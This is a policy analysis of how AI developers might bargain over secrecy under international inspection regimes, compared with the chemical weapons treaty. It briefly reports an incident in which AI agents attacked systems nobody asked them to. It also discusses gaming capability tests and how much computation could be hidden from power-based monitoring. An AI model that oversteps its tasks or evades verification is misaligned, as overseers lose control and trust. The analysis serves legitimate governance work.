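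Inspection is still mostly a subject for researchers. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (2026), Shih, Song and colleagues discuss several ways for the two countries to check each other's commitments, but conclude that workable arrangements need more research and testing. No existing body can do these inspections either. In *The World Has Arms Control Regimes* (2026), Sofi points out that the OPCW cannot make a San Francisco company hand over its safety tests, even tests of whether a model can help someone make a chemical weapon.

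The chemical manufacturers had a draft treaty to comment on, but AI developers have only domestic laws, voluntary codes and their own proposals. Their statements are therefore indirect evidence of what they would ask for in treaty talks. For example, a company that welcomes an American evaluator it has chosen may be less willing to accept a Chinese one.

### Three reasons for secrecy

AI companies have much the same commercial reason for secrecy as the chemical companies. Much of a developer's advantage lies in know-how, such as how it selects and mixes its training data, and a rival could copy that know-how without stealing anything else.

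AI developers also fear theft of the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights would need only computers to run the model, whereas someone who copied a chemical plant's documents would still have to build a plant. Descriptions of a company's security are also sensitive because they could help someone steal the weights.

The remaining reason is that a detailed report on how testers got past a model's safeguards could help someone else do the same and misuse the model. This may partly explain why, as Sofi noticed, developers publish tests of whether their models could help cause a pandemic but do not typically say whether the same models could help with a chemical attack. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has advertised for a policy manager for chemical weapons and explosives, and OpenAI reportedly advertised a similar job, but outsiders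 may never see the results of that work.

These reasons justify different kinds of secrecy, although a company can describe all of them as "security".

| Reason | What the company would withhold | Whom it fears | Would showing it only to inspectors be safe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial advantage | Training methods, choice of data | Competitors | Partly: inspectors can remember what they saw |
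| Theft of weights | The weights, details of security | Hackers, foreign governments | Partly: safer if the weights stay on the company's computers |
| Misuse | Ways around safeguards, some weapons tests | Criminals, terrorists | Mostly: the main danger is publication |

The risk of misuse is therefore a good reason not to publish a test, but it hardly justifies withholding the test from a qualified inspector. Sofi proposes that developers submit their weapons tests to an outside body of experts, which would address the misuse problem and mean that companies were no longer the only judges of their own results.

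### Redactions in the American state laws

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. Developers may redact whatever is necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

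Anthropic had asked for something close to this. In July 2025 it proposed a transparency law requiring companies to publish their safety frameworks with reasonable redactions, and it endorsed SB 53 before the governor signed it. OpenAI was more concerned about duplicate rules. In an August 2025 letter to the governor, it suggested that California treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with the federal government. The final law did this only in a limited way, by allowing the state to accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on reporting incidents.

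SB 53 also exempts companies' incident reports from California's public records law. American chemical manufacturers wanted a similar exemption from the federal Freedom of Information Act. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not. California therefore gets documents that the companies write and redact themselves, with no routine inspection to check them.

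New York's RAISE Act will add similar duties when it takes effect in 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 let companies redact trade secrets from the published copy of their safety plans, but state officials could ask for a copy with only the redactions that federal law required. This handles trade secrets better than a single redacted document would, because officials can see what the company removed. The weakness is that officials still depend on the company's description of what it does.

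Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has acknowledged that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Even an honest company might leave out a result that an outsider would think important.

### The European code and the training-data summary

The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers of the most capable models send their safety frameworks and model reports to the European Commission's AI Office. When the code calls for publication, they can publish summaries and remove sensitive commercial information and anything whose release would weaken their safeguards.

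The large developers disagreed about whether to sign:

- OpenAI and Anthropic signed the whole code.
- Google signed too, but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could hold back AI development in Europe.
- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the chapter on safety and security, and objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules.
- Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

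xAI's choice is revealing because the chapter it accepted covers the most serious risks. The chapters it rejected cover documentation and copyright, which have more to do with how a company built its model and what data it used.

The AI Act also requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, whether or not they sign the code. The summary is meant to be comprehensive but not technically detailed, and to take account of trade secrets. Under the Commission's template, a large developer must name the top 10 percent of the internet domains it collected data from, ranked by how much it took. Smaller companies can name fewer.

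A developer that collected text from two million domains would name 200,000 of them, enough for many publishers to find out whether the company had used their work. A competitor would learn much less, because the list would not show how the company filtered the text or how often it used each source in training. In that respect the template resembles the broad production ranges that the chemical manufacturers wanted. The template would also be of little use to a safety inspector, who would want to know how the company filtered and used the text.

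### Lawsuits over training data

California has a separate law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish a general description of the datasets used to develop their generative AI systems, including the sources of the data, the number of data points and whether the company bought or licensed any of it. xAI sued the state in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. It argued that its choice of datasets was a trade secret, so forcing it to disclose them would take its property without compensation. It also argued that the law violated its right to free speech.

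In March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued. The ruling left open whether a more specific secrecy claim might succeed. OpenAI and Anthropic took an easier approach and published short, general descriptions. If a few vague paragraphs satisfy the law, companies have little reason to fight it, but the public doesn't learn much from them.

An earlier lawsuit shows that a developer can open its training data to opponents under strict conditions. In September 2024, OpenAI and a group of authors suing it for copyright infringement agreed on rules for inspecting the data. The authors' representatives could examine it at an OpenAI office in San Francisco, on a secured computer with no internet connection. They had to sign confidentiality agreements, could not bring in phones or cameras, and could take only limited notes.

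The arrangement resembles the locked container in the second American trial inspection, which kept sensitive drawings at the chemical plant. It is also better evidence of what a company can tolerate than the company's public statements, because the people looking at the data were seeking damages from OpenAI. But a court backed the request and could punish anyone who broke the rules, and an international inspectorate might have neither advantage.

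### Anthropic's offer to admit evaluators

In September 2026, Amodei made a much larger offer in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposing that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check that the company was following its safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He modeled this on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to the plan without waiting for other companies.

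One reason was an incident that summer, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could do catastrophic damage. The finished model's test scores might not have shown how such behaviour arose, which helps explain why evaluators would need to see the training process.

Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by late November. The *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*, which the heads of AI companies signed, called for similar steps across the industry.

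This access goes well beyond what the chemical manufacturers offered, because an evaluator with an employee's access could see how the company works day after day. The commercial risk is also greater, since the engineer at Luling learned valuable secrets in two and a half days and an embedded evaluator might stay for months.

But Anthropic can choose its evaluators. Amodei named METR, an American research organisation that tests AI models, as an example. Such a group is not a competitor and depends on companies' trust for future work, which makes it safer for Anthropic than a multinational inspection team, but also less independent. The offer shows that deep access is practical for a frontier developer, but not whether Anthropic would give the same access to inspectors it could not choose.

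Amodei was more cautious about other countries. The September plan called for democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify what authoritarian governments do. The November essay called for coordinating with China while "holding the line" on export controls, and did not propose inviting Chinese inspectors to San Francisco.

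### The leaked bill

In October 2026, between the two essays, Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic was proposing and had shared with a few congressional offices. The draft accepted outside evaluation but made it difficult for the government to act on the results.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a bill under which evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine each company and its models. The company could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent danger of a kind listed in the bill would have 72 hours to report it.

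Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. As described, the bill would not have let the government block a model merely because it helped people make nerve agent.

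Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objected that evaluators could certify themselves. A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would have set standards and licensed evaluators. The lawyer Charlie Bullock argued that without these measures, auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. The ban on payment by result would not prevent this, since an evaluator who was too strict could still lose the next contract.

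The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The court would consider how blocking the model would harm the company, its users and the public, but the draft did not require it to consider the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim thought the bill showed Anthropic's business interests prevailing over its safety concerns. Hashim also gave another possible explanation, that the company wanted protection from arbitrary orders because the Trump administration had treated it badly. Both could be true, and a company with either motive would ask for much the same court procedure.

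Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft did not include everything the company wanted to see in law. According to the statement, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, some of the ideas in Amodei's September essay were too new. Mowshowitz answered that by circulating a bill, a company shows lawmakers what it would accept. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft.

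In his essay of 30 November, Amodei asked for much stronger powers. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the essay's five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and limits on capabilities that outrun a company's safeguards.

| | Draft bill, October 2026 | Amodei's essay, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies, or outside groups they license |
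| What the government can block | A model's release or use | Release, and also an internal training run |
| How it can block it | By persuading a federal court | Through a defined administrative process |
| State laws on frontier AI | Mostly overridden | Mostly left in place, with federal law as a minimum |

This is a large change for six weeks. Critics of the draft may have persuaded Anthropic, or it may have held the stronger views all along and asked Congress for what seemed achievable. Democrats had also won both houses of Congress in November, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) predicted that they would be more willing to pass AI legislation. A bill is usually better evidence of a company's bargaining position than an essay, because it specifies who decides and on what grounds. Until Anthropic circulates a revised bill, its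 position on government power remains uncertain.

Its position on disclosure is more consistent. Under the November plan, companies would disclose serious incidents but give the sensitive details only to independent evaluators or regulators. They would also assess their internal models, partly because a thief could steal these as easily as released ones. Confidential disclosure of this kind is easier to reconcile with inspection than withholding the information altogether.

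### OpenAI's capability limits

OpenAI published a proposal a few hours after Amodei's. In it, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would raise the limits only after proving that their safeguards were adequate. Parekh notes that OpenAI's proposal included no government role and no means of enforcement. Amodei wanted Congress to create an agency that could stop a training run.

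The two companies also disagreed about what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, The Next Web reported in November 2026. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and perplexity measures how well it predicts the words that actually follow. Perplexity equals one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to those words.

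Suppose a model gives the correct word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in the next. The two probabilities multiply to 1/16, whose square root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. The model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would appeal to a company that wants to protect its secrets. An inspector could calculate it by running the model on a chosen text, without seeing the weights or learning how the company trained the model. By contrast, a limit on training compute would require the company to account for its computers. In September, Amodei suggested limiting the compute used for research as one option, but by November preferred thresholds based on what a model can do.

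On 4 December Anthropic published its models' perplexity figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work with OpenAI. But Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. For example, a company that knew the test text in advance could train its model on it. Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success at tasks. This training can make a model much more capable without making it better at predicting text.

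Kaplan's objection is strong, because a limit that a company can avoid by changing its training method would have little effect. The publication is still useful evidence about secrecy. Although no law required it to, Anthropic released a figure from which rivals can learn something about the quality of its models. It would be more significant if a company let someone else choose the text and run the test.

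### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, a Trump adviser on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to the December 2026 Axios report *AI leaders beg*. Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, often through rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. Donald Rumsfeld made a similar argument about large chemical companies to the Senate in 1997.

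*David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Sacks asked in September why AI companies needed the government's permission to slow down. Part of the answer is competition. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it could not show that its safety measures were adequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. Kaplan, quoted by Sofi, explained that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Companies could agree to slow down together, but Amodei noted that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support.

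*Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks preferred product liability to an approval system. Liability would spare companies routine inspections, though a lawsuit can force a company to disclose documents after something has gone wrong. But liability works poorly for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei wants both liability and an approval system, and argues that complying with safety rules should not protect a company from lawsuits.

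Some critics who reject Sacks's position also distrust Anthropic's motives. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in that position has an interest in rules that would preserve its lead.

The charge fits the October draft better than the November plan. A company trying to capture its regulator would want evaluators it could choose and pay, courts that could overrule officials, and no stricter state laws, all of which the draft offered. Under the November plan, an agency could stop a company from training a model that was too capable for its safeguards. This would normally affect the leading companies first, including Anthropic. Embedded evaluators could still heavily burden a small competitor, so a government worried about capture could require them only of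 the largest developers, as California did with the main duties in SB 53.

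## Which of the chemical industry's demands would AI developers repeat?

AI developers would probably repeat most of what the chemical manufacturers asked for. Several demands would change, mainly because a trained model is much easier to copy than a chemical plant. No developer has had to state its terms for a treaty, so these forecasts are based on how developers have responded to domestic rules and on whether the manufacturers' reasons also apply to them.

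| Demand | Would AI developers repeat it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A part in drafting | Likely | Strong: they are already writing bills and proposals |
| Figures in ranges | Likely in altered form, perhaps just "below the limit" | Moderate: they prefer general disclosures about training |
| Site agreements | Likely in altered form, with cloud companies as parties | Moderate: OpenAI has accepted detailed rules for one data inspection |
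| Notice and caps on visits | Likely in altered form, as limits on time and disruption | Weak: no developer has faced the question |
| Managed access | Likely | Strong: companies and defence ministries would both want it |
| Analysis on site | Likely, and stricter | Strong: a copy of the weights is the product |
| A say in who inspects | Likely | Moderate: Anthropic chooses its own evaluators |
| Compensation for leaks | Unlikely | Weak: it rests mostly on silence |
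| Equal burdens on foreign rivals | Likely | Strong: developers already cite competition as a reason not to slow down alone |

### A part in drafting

The manufacturers spent five years travelling to Geneva to influence a text that governments controlled. AI developers have started earlier, with Anthropic circulating a federal bill and OpenAI proposing capability limits before any government has offered them inspection rules to comment on. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies also signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

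Governments would have a practical reason to listen to AI developers, because few diplomats have experience managing a training run. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, proposes a new AI inspectorate modelled on the OPCW, especially in how it involves industry.

The OPCW's structure also favours countries with large industries. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of five international security agreements, explains that each region must give some of its seats on the OPCW's Executive Council to the countries with the most advanced chemical industries. A similar rule for AI would almost guarantee seats for the United States and China, so developers in each country could lobby a government that sits on the council.

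The developers might not agree, though. The chemical associations brought joint positions to Geneva, but Anthropic and OpenAI still disagree about what a limit should measure.

### Training compute in ranges

The manufacturers wanted to declare production in ranges because competitors could combine exact figures to reconstruct a process, as the SRI study had warned. Developers have the same reason to be vague about training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates the operations in a training run as 6 × parameters (the learned numbers in the model) × training tokens (the word fragments it trains on), so a competitor who knew the exact compute and one of these figures could estimate the other.

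In an invented example, a developer declares that a training run used 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and a rival has learned from a conference talk that the training data came to 2 × 10¹³ tokens. The rival divides 3 × 10²⁶ by 6 × 2 × 10¹³ and gets about 2.5 trillion parameters. From that, the rival can estimate what the model costs to run and how the developer balanced size against data. If the developer declares only "10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations", the same calculation gives anything from 0.83 trillion to 8.3 trillion parameters, a tenfold range from which the rival learns very little.

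A declared range may also tell an inspector very little. Suppose the treaty limits training runs to 5 × 10²⁶ operations. A company that used 3 × 10²⁶ has complied and one that used 8 × 10²⁶ has not, but both can truthfully declare a range of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷. The limit therefore has to be the boundary between two ranges. The two companies must then file different declarations, while a rival can still only place a company's figure within a fivefold range. The chemical treaty does this for Schedule 3 chemicals, where the lowest range ends at 200 tonnes, the threshold for routine inspection of a plant.

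Even with well-placed boundaries between ranges, a company could declare the wrong range. To catch a company that used 5.1 × 10²⁶ operations and declared the lower range, inspectors would need to measure the total to within about 2 percent, so they would need to see the records behind the declaration. Ranges therefore hide the exact figure from rivals and foreign officials but not from inspectors. Developers may ask to prove only that a run stayed below the limit.

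In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) found that existing rules in the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on companies to report their own compute figures, with no independent technical check. Ansari also cites an estimate that training compute for frontier models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a developer would pass through a tenfold range in about 20 months, and if a treaty used fixed ranges, every leading company would soon be in the top one.

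### Weights, tests and managed access

The manufacturers wanted analysis on site because a sample that left the plant might reveal part of a process. A copy of an AI developer's weights would give away the whole product. The 2.5 trillion parameters in the example would take up about five terabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a portable drive. Developers would almost certainly insist that inspectors run tests on the company's own computers, much as OpenAI made opposing lawyers examine its training data at its office. Their governments would probably agree, since a foreign state could use stolen weights for military purposes.

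A ban on drives and phones would protect a model's weights better than it would protect a chemical recipe. The engineer at Luling left with the process in memory, but nobody can memorise the trillions of numbers that make up the weights. An inspector could still remember how a company filters its training data.

Developers would probably also want a fixed list of tests, much as the manufacturers wanted inspectors to look only for listed chemicals. But a company that knows the tests can train its model to pass them. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, adds that the tests may contain secrets, since testing whether a model understands biological weapons requires some of the same knowledge. The inspectors would therefore want to keep their questions secret from the company, which would also be keeping its model secret from them.

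Governments would support AI developers' demand for managed access more strongly than they supported the chemical industry's, because frontier developers do military work. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that a single computing cluster may serve commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector checking one training run could learn which sites support national security work and how quickly a country can mobilise its computers. A company that asked to cover part of its data centre would probably have the Pentagon's support.

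### Agreements, notice and caps

Site agreements would suit developers for the same reason they suited chemical plants, which is that they settle what inspectors can access before the inspectors arrive. But many developers rent computers from cloud companies, so the building's owner would have to sign too, and the owner's other customers might object to inspectors near their data. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months, so an agreement that lists approved equipment could be out of date within a year or two. Developers would probably prefer one that sets general rules for access without listing specific machines.

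Long notice would weaken AI inspections more than chemical ones. A chemical company with five days' warning can remove papers, but its reactors will still be there and may hold residue. An AI company could stop a training run, delete the files and move the weights in much less than five days. Inspectors would need records that the company could not rewrite after receiving notice. Daley's proposed agreement would require companies to keep tamper-evident logs at all times. A developer that accepted this requirement could have a few days' notice without gaining much chance to hide a violation.

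A cap on visits would also work differently with so few sites. If the chemical treaty's cap of 20 inspections a year applied to a country with 40 large AI data centres, each could be inspected every two years. Developers might care less about the number of visits than about how much computing time and how many staff the tests required. Anthropic has already accepted evaluators who stay on site, though it chose them.

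### Who inspects, and who reads the results

The manufacturers worried that inspectors would return to jobs in the industry. AI developers have more reason to worry. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that OPCW and nuclear inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer on frontier models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Even the best-paid inspector could almost quadruple their salary by joining a developer. Some proposed that chemical inspectors wait five years before returning to industry, but few AI engineers would accept that wait on top of the pay cut.

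Wasil and colleagues suggest that an AI agency could attract better people if it did constructive research as well as policing. But inspectors who also built AI systems would have more use for what they saw during inspections.

The inspectors' nationality would be harder to settle. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 inspection and monitoring mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and found that bilateral treaties used the two sides' own inspectors 95 percent of the time. Chinese government inspectors might therefore come to San Francisco under an agreement between the United States and China. American developers would want a veto over individual inspectors, but there would be no treaty if a country rejected everyone the other side proposed.

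Developers would also care about who saw the inspectors' findings. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a draft treaty under which a technical body would give everything it received, including inspection results, to both the American and Chinese governments. The draft cites nuclear inspectors' duty to protect commercial secrets as a precedent, but it offers a company little protection when the government that company fears most gets the full report. Developers would almost certainly ask for something closer to the chemical treaty's Confidentiality Annex.

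### Compensation

No frontier developer seems to have asked for compensation if an inspector leaks its secrets. This is weak evidence that none will, because nobody has yet proposed foreign inspections without the developer's consent. But the demand would make less sense for AI. A government could afford to compensate a chemical company for a stolen paint formula, but the theft of a frontier model might cost billions of dollars and strengthen a foreign military, and compensation would repair only some of the damage.

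Theft would be easier to prove in one respect, because copied weights would match the original number for number. But a foreign government could use them in secret, and the owner would never get to compare them. Stolen training methods would be as hard to trace as a stolen catalyst. Developers would probably focus on preventing leaks, though they might still ask Congress for a law like the 1998 one that lets chemical companies claim compensation.

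### Equal burdens on foreign rivals

American developers would insist that Chinese companies face the same inspections. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, partly because competitors would carry on. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

The second statement asks for more than equal treatment, and China is unlikely to accept it as the basis for a deal. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not agree to slow down on terms that leave it permanently in second place. Even if inspections were identical in both countries, the Chinese government could still see them as unequal, because the export controls that Amodei wants to keep would prevent it from buying the best chips.

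At Canberra, the chemical manufacturers answered a similar complaint by calling for free trade in chemicals. Anthropic has made no comparable offer on chips, so its demand for equal burdens may be harder to turn into an agreement.

### How well the chemical comparison fits

Researchers compared AI with arms control before developers proposed limits of their own. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that, with enough preparation, the main problems of checking AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors had managed. The United States and the Soviet Union had even told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. But Baker's conclusion depended on researchers finding ways to inspect AI chips without exposing what was on them. Baker also found that all the strongest nuclear inspection systems grew out of weaker ones,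 which is a good reason to start with limited AI inspections rather than wait for perfect ones.

Wasil and colleagues expected countries to accept intrusion in proportion to the danger they saw. On that view, a serious AI accident would weaken the developers' bargaining position. The failed biological weapons protocol is a reason not to rely on this, since even the danger of germ warfare did not persuade the United States to accept visits.

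The chemical treaty covers thousands of plants, while only a few companies train frontier models, so AI developers would be harder to keep anonymous. The OPCW tries to store data without identifying the plant, but in a file on six AI companies, the size of a cluster might be enough to identify its owner. With so few developers, however, inspectors could hold a trial inspection at every one and negotiate a separate agreement with each, which was never possible for 10,000 chemical plants.

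Most of the chemical industry's argument with inspectors was about substances with ordinary uses, such as thiodiglycol and phosgene. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore overstate the difference between chemicals and AI when they say AI is harder to inspect because sarin has no civilian use, while one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. AI may still be harder to inspect for another reason. Chemical inspectors could at least measure a quantity and identify a molecule, but AI inspectors may have to judge whether an ability is dangerous, and experts can disagree about that after seeing all the evidence.

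The difference in speed is more serious. The chemical treaty's members took 23 years to add the novichok agents to its lists. If members of an AI treaty took three years to change a test, inspectors could spend most of that time testing for the wrong thing.

### Does AI's physical footprint make inspection easier?

A large AI data centre is easier to find from outside than a nerve-agent factory, because it uses a lot of power and gives off heat. Ansari adds that governments can control access to the chips, since fewer than two dozen factories could make advanced ones as of 2023. This would help with undeclared sites, for which the chemical treaty relies on challenge inspections that nobody has requested.

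Andersson Sundén and colleagues would use the footprint to avoid that problem. Their proposed agency would continuously monitor power grids, chip exports and cloud services, and an unusual reading would trigger an inspection without any government having to accuse another. Companies might like this too, since an automatic alarm carries less stigma than an accusation. But a false alarm could send inspectors into a company that had done nothing wrong.

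Finding a data centre does not reveal what its computers are doing. According to research that Ansari cites, software can recognise AI training from power and network data with 95 percent accuracy, but only when the operator isn't trying to fool it. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites. Start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, but these are much smaller than frontier models, so the method is not yet an easy way around a treaty.

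*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) measured how much computation a cheat could hide from a verifier who saw only a machine's power use. In the worst case, the verifier could not rule out hidden work equal to 116 percent of the machine's declared capacity. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use could hide at least 41 percent. On a cluster able to perform 10²⁶ operations in the period, that would be 4.1 × 10²⁵, about four times the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. When the verifier could repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the figure fell to 5.9 percent. Inspectors would therefore need access to the computing work itself to get a useful answer.

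Monitoring from outside can expose secrets as well. Daley warns that even limited compliance data, combined with satellite images, hiring and publications, might show how often a company runs experiments. As AI gets better at such analysis, a government may learn more from data it collected years earlier. A country that expects this will want to share less, so its rivals will be less sure that it is complying and more likely to demand access. On this argument, better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach.

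The footprint therefore gives AI inspectors an advantage in finding large sites, but a much smaller one in proving what happened there. The hardest bargaining over secrecy would still be about access to the computers.

### Proving a fact without showing the data

Some of that conflict might disappear if a company could prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. In a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation convinces someone that a statement is true while disclosing nothing else. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, designed one for language models. It works in this order:

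1. The auditor chooses what to measure, such as how well the model predicts text, and what score would pass.
2. The developer commits to the weights by handing over a cryptographic fingerprint, after which it cannot substitute another model.
3. The auditor chooses the test text.
4. The developer runs the model on the text and returns the score with a proof.
5. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights.

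The developer sees the test text only after committing to the weights, so it cannot train the model on the test. The method can calculate perplexity, so it would address one of Kaplan's objections to OpenAI's proposed measure. A prototype took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters. If the time grew in proportion to model size, the 2.5 trillion parameters in the earlier example would take about seven hours, which would be acceptable for an occasional inspection.

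But the proof applies to a finished model and cannot show how much compute the developer used to train it. Producing a proof for a whole training run is still impractical. An earlier system needed about 15 minutes to prove each training step of a small image-recognition network, and training a large language model takes many thousands of much bigger steps. The auditor also has to know the model's architecture, which some developers would want to keep secret.

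Another method is confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts data so that the machine's operator cannot read it. The processor also issues a signed report of the software it loaded, which outsiders can use to check that the agreed program ran. Harack describes a demonstration by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the non-profit OpenMined, in which the parties inspected the code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. Neither side had to show its data to the other, so the method could also keep an inspector's test questions secret.

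Confidential computing hardware is improving quickly. In April 2026 Ansari wrote that it did not yet work across several AI chips. Two months later, Asad and Grunseid reported in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) that it slowed training on eight linked chips by 10 to 13 percent. They work for a company in the field, and they measured speed without testing security. Their test also used far fewer chips than frontier training, which uses thousands across many machines.

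According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, designers have made confidential computing fast by sacrificing resistance to physical attack. This weakness would matter more under a treaty than in ordinary business. A cloud customer may be willing to trust a large provider not to tamper with its own chips, but under a treaty, the company or government with a reason to cheat might have the machine in its own building. Harack thinks the present technology is probably good enough to protect commercial models but not state secrets, because a government as capable as the American or Chinese one might break it.

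Inspectors could also repeat a sample of the company's work and compare the results. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) proposes this for fine-tuning, further training of an existing model, because running all of a large model's training inside secure hardware is impractical. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that a verifier who knows the right settings can reproduce a model's output exactly, so a company could not blame a mismatch on random noise.

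Sampling can be effective even when inspectors check very little. If a company had falsified 1 percent of its records, inspectors who repeated 100 randomly chosen pieces of work would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one false record. If they repeated 300, the chance would be about 95 percent. British inspectors applied this principle by picking batch numbers at random in a chemical plant.

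The company must not be able to change its records after learning which ones the inspectors want. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a device that would tap a cluster's network cables and record the traffic for later checks. Harack suggests repeating the work in a neutral data centre that both sides oversee, so that neither has to trust the other's machines. The network device is only a design, and neither idea would reveal a cluster that a company had not declared.

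### Would developers still want managed access?

They would, at least for several years. Of Ansari's verification methods, only physical inspection is ready to use now. Meters built into AI chips might need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread. If work had begun when Ansari was writing, they would be widespread some time between late 2031 and 2034. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended building a fully verifiable data centre, which would be a sensible place to test the methods before a treaty depended on them.

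Better technology would also give inspectors new things to check in person. They would have to confirm that the seals on secure chips were intact, that the network taps covered every cable and that the next room held no unlisted machines. The company would want to cover other customers' equipment during the visit, and its government might want to hide a military system.

Some questions also cannot be answered by calculation. Anthropic's outside evaluators check whether the company follows its own safety practices, which may mean reading internal documents and asking staff why they made an exception. A proof about the finished model would not show whether the company followed those practices. Daley adds that a proof cannot settle how much remaining risk Washington or Beijing should accept, or who should judge ambiguous evidence.

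Developers may still argue that a successful proof makes a visit unnecessary. If a treaty limits what a finished model can do, this could become a good argument once the method works at full scale, provided the company has shown inspectors the right model. The argument would be much weaker if the treaty limits training compute, because a company could give valid proofs for every run it declared and carry out an illegal one somewhere else.
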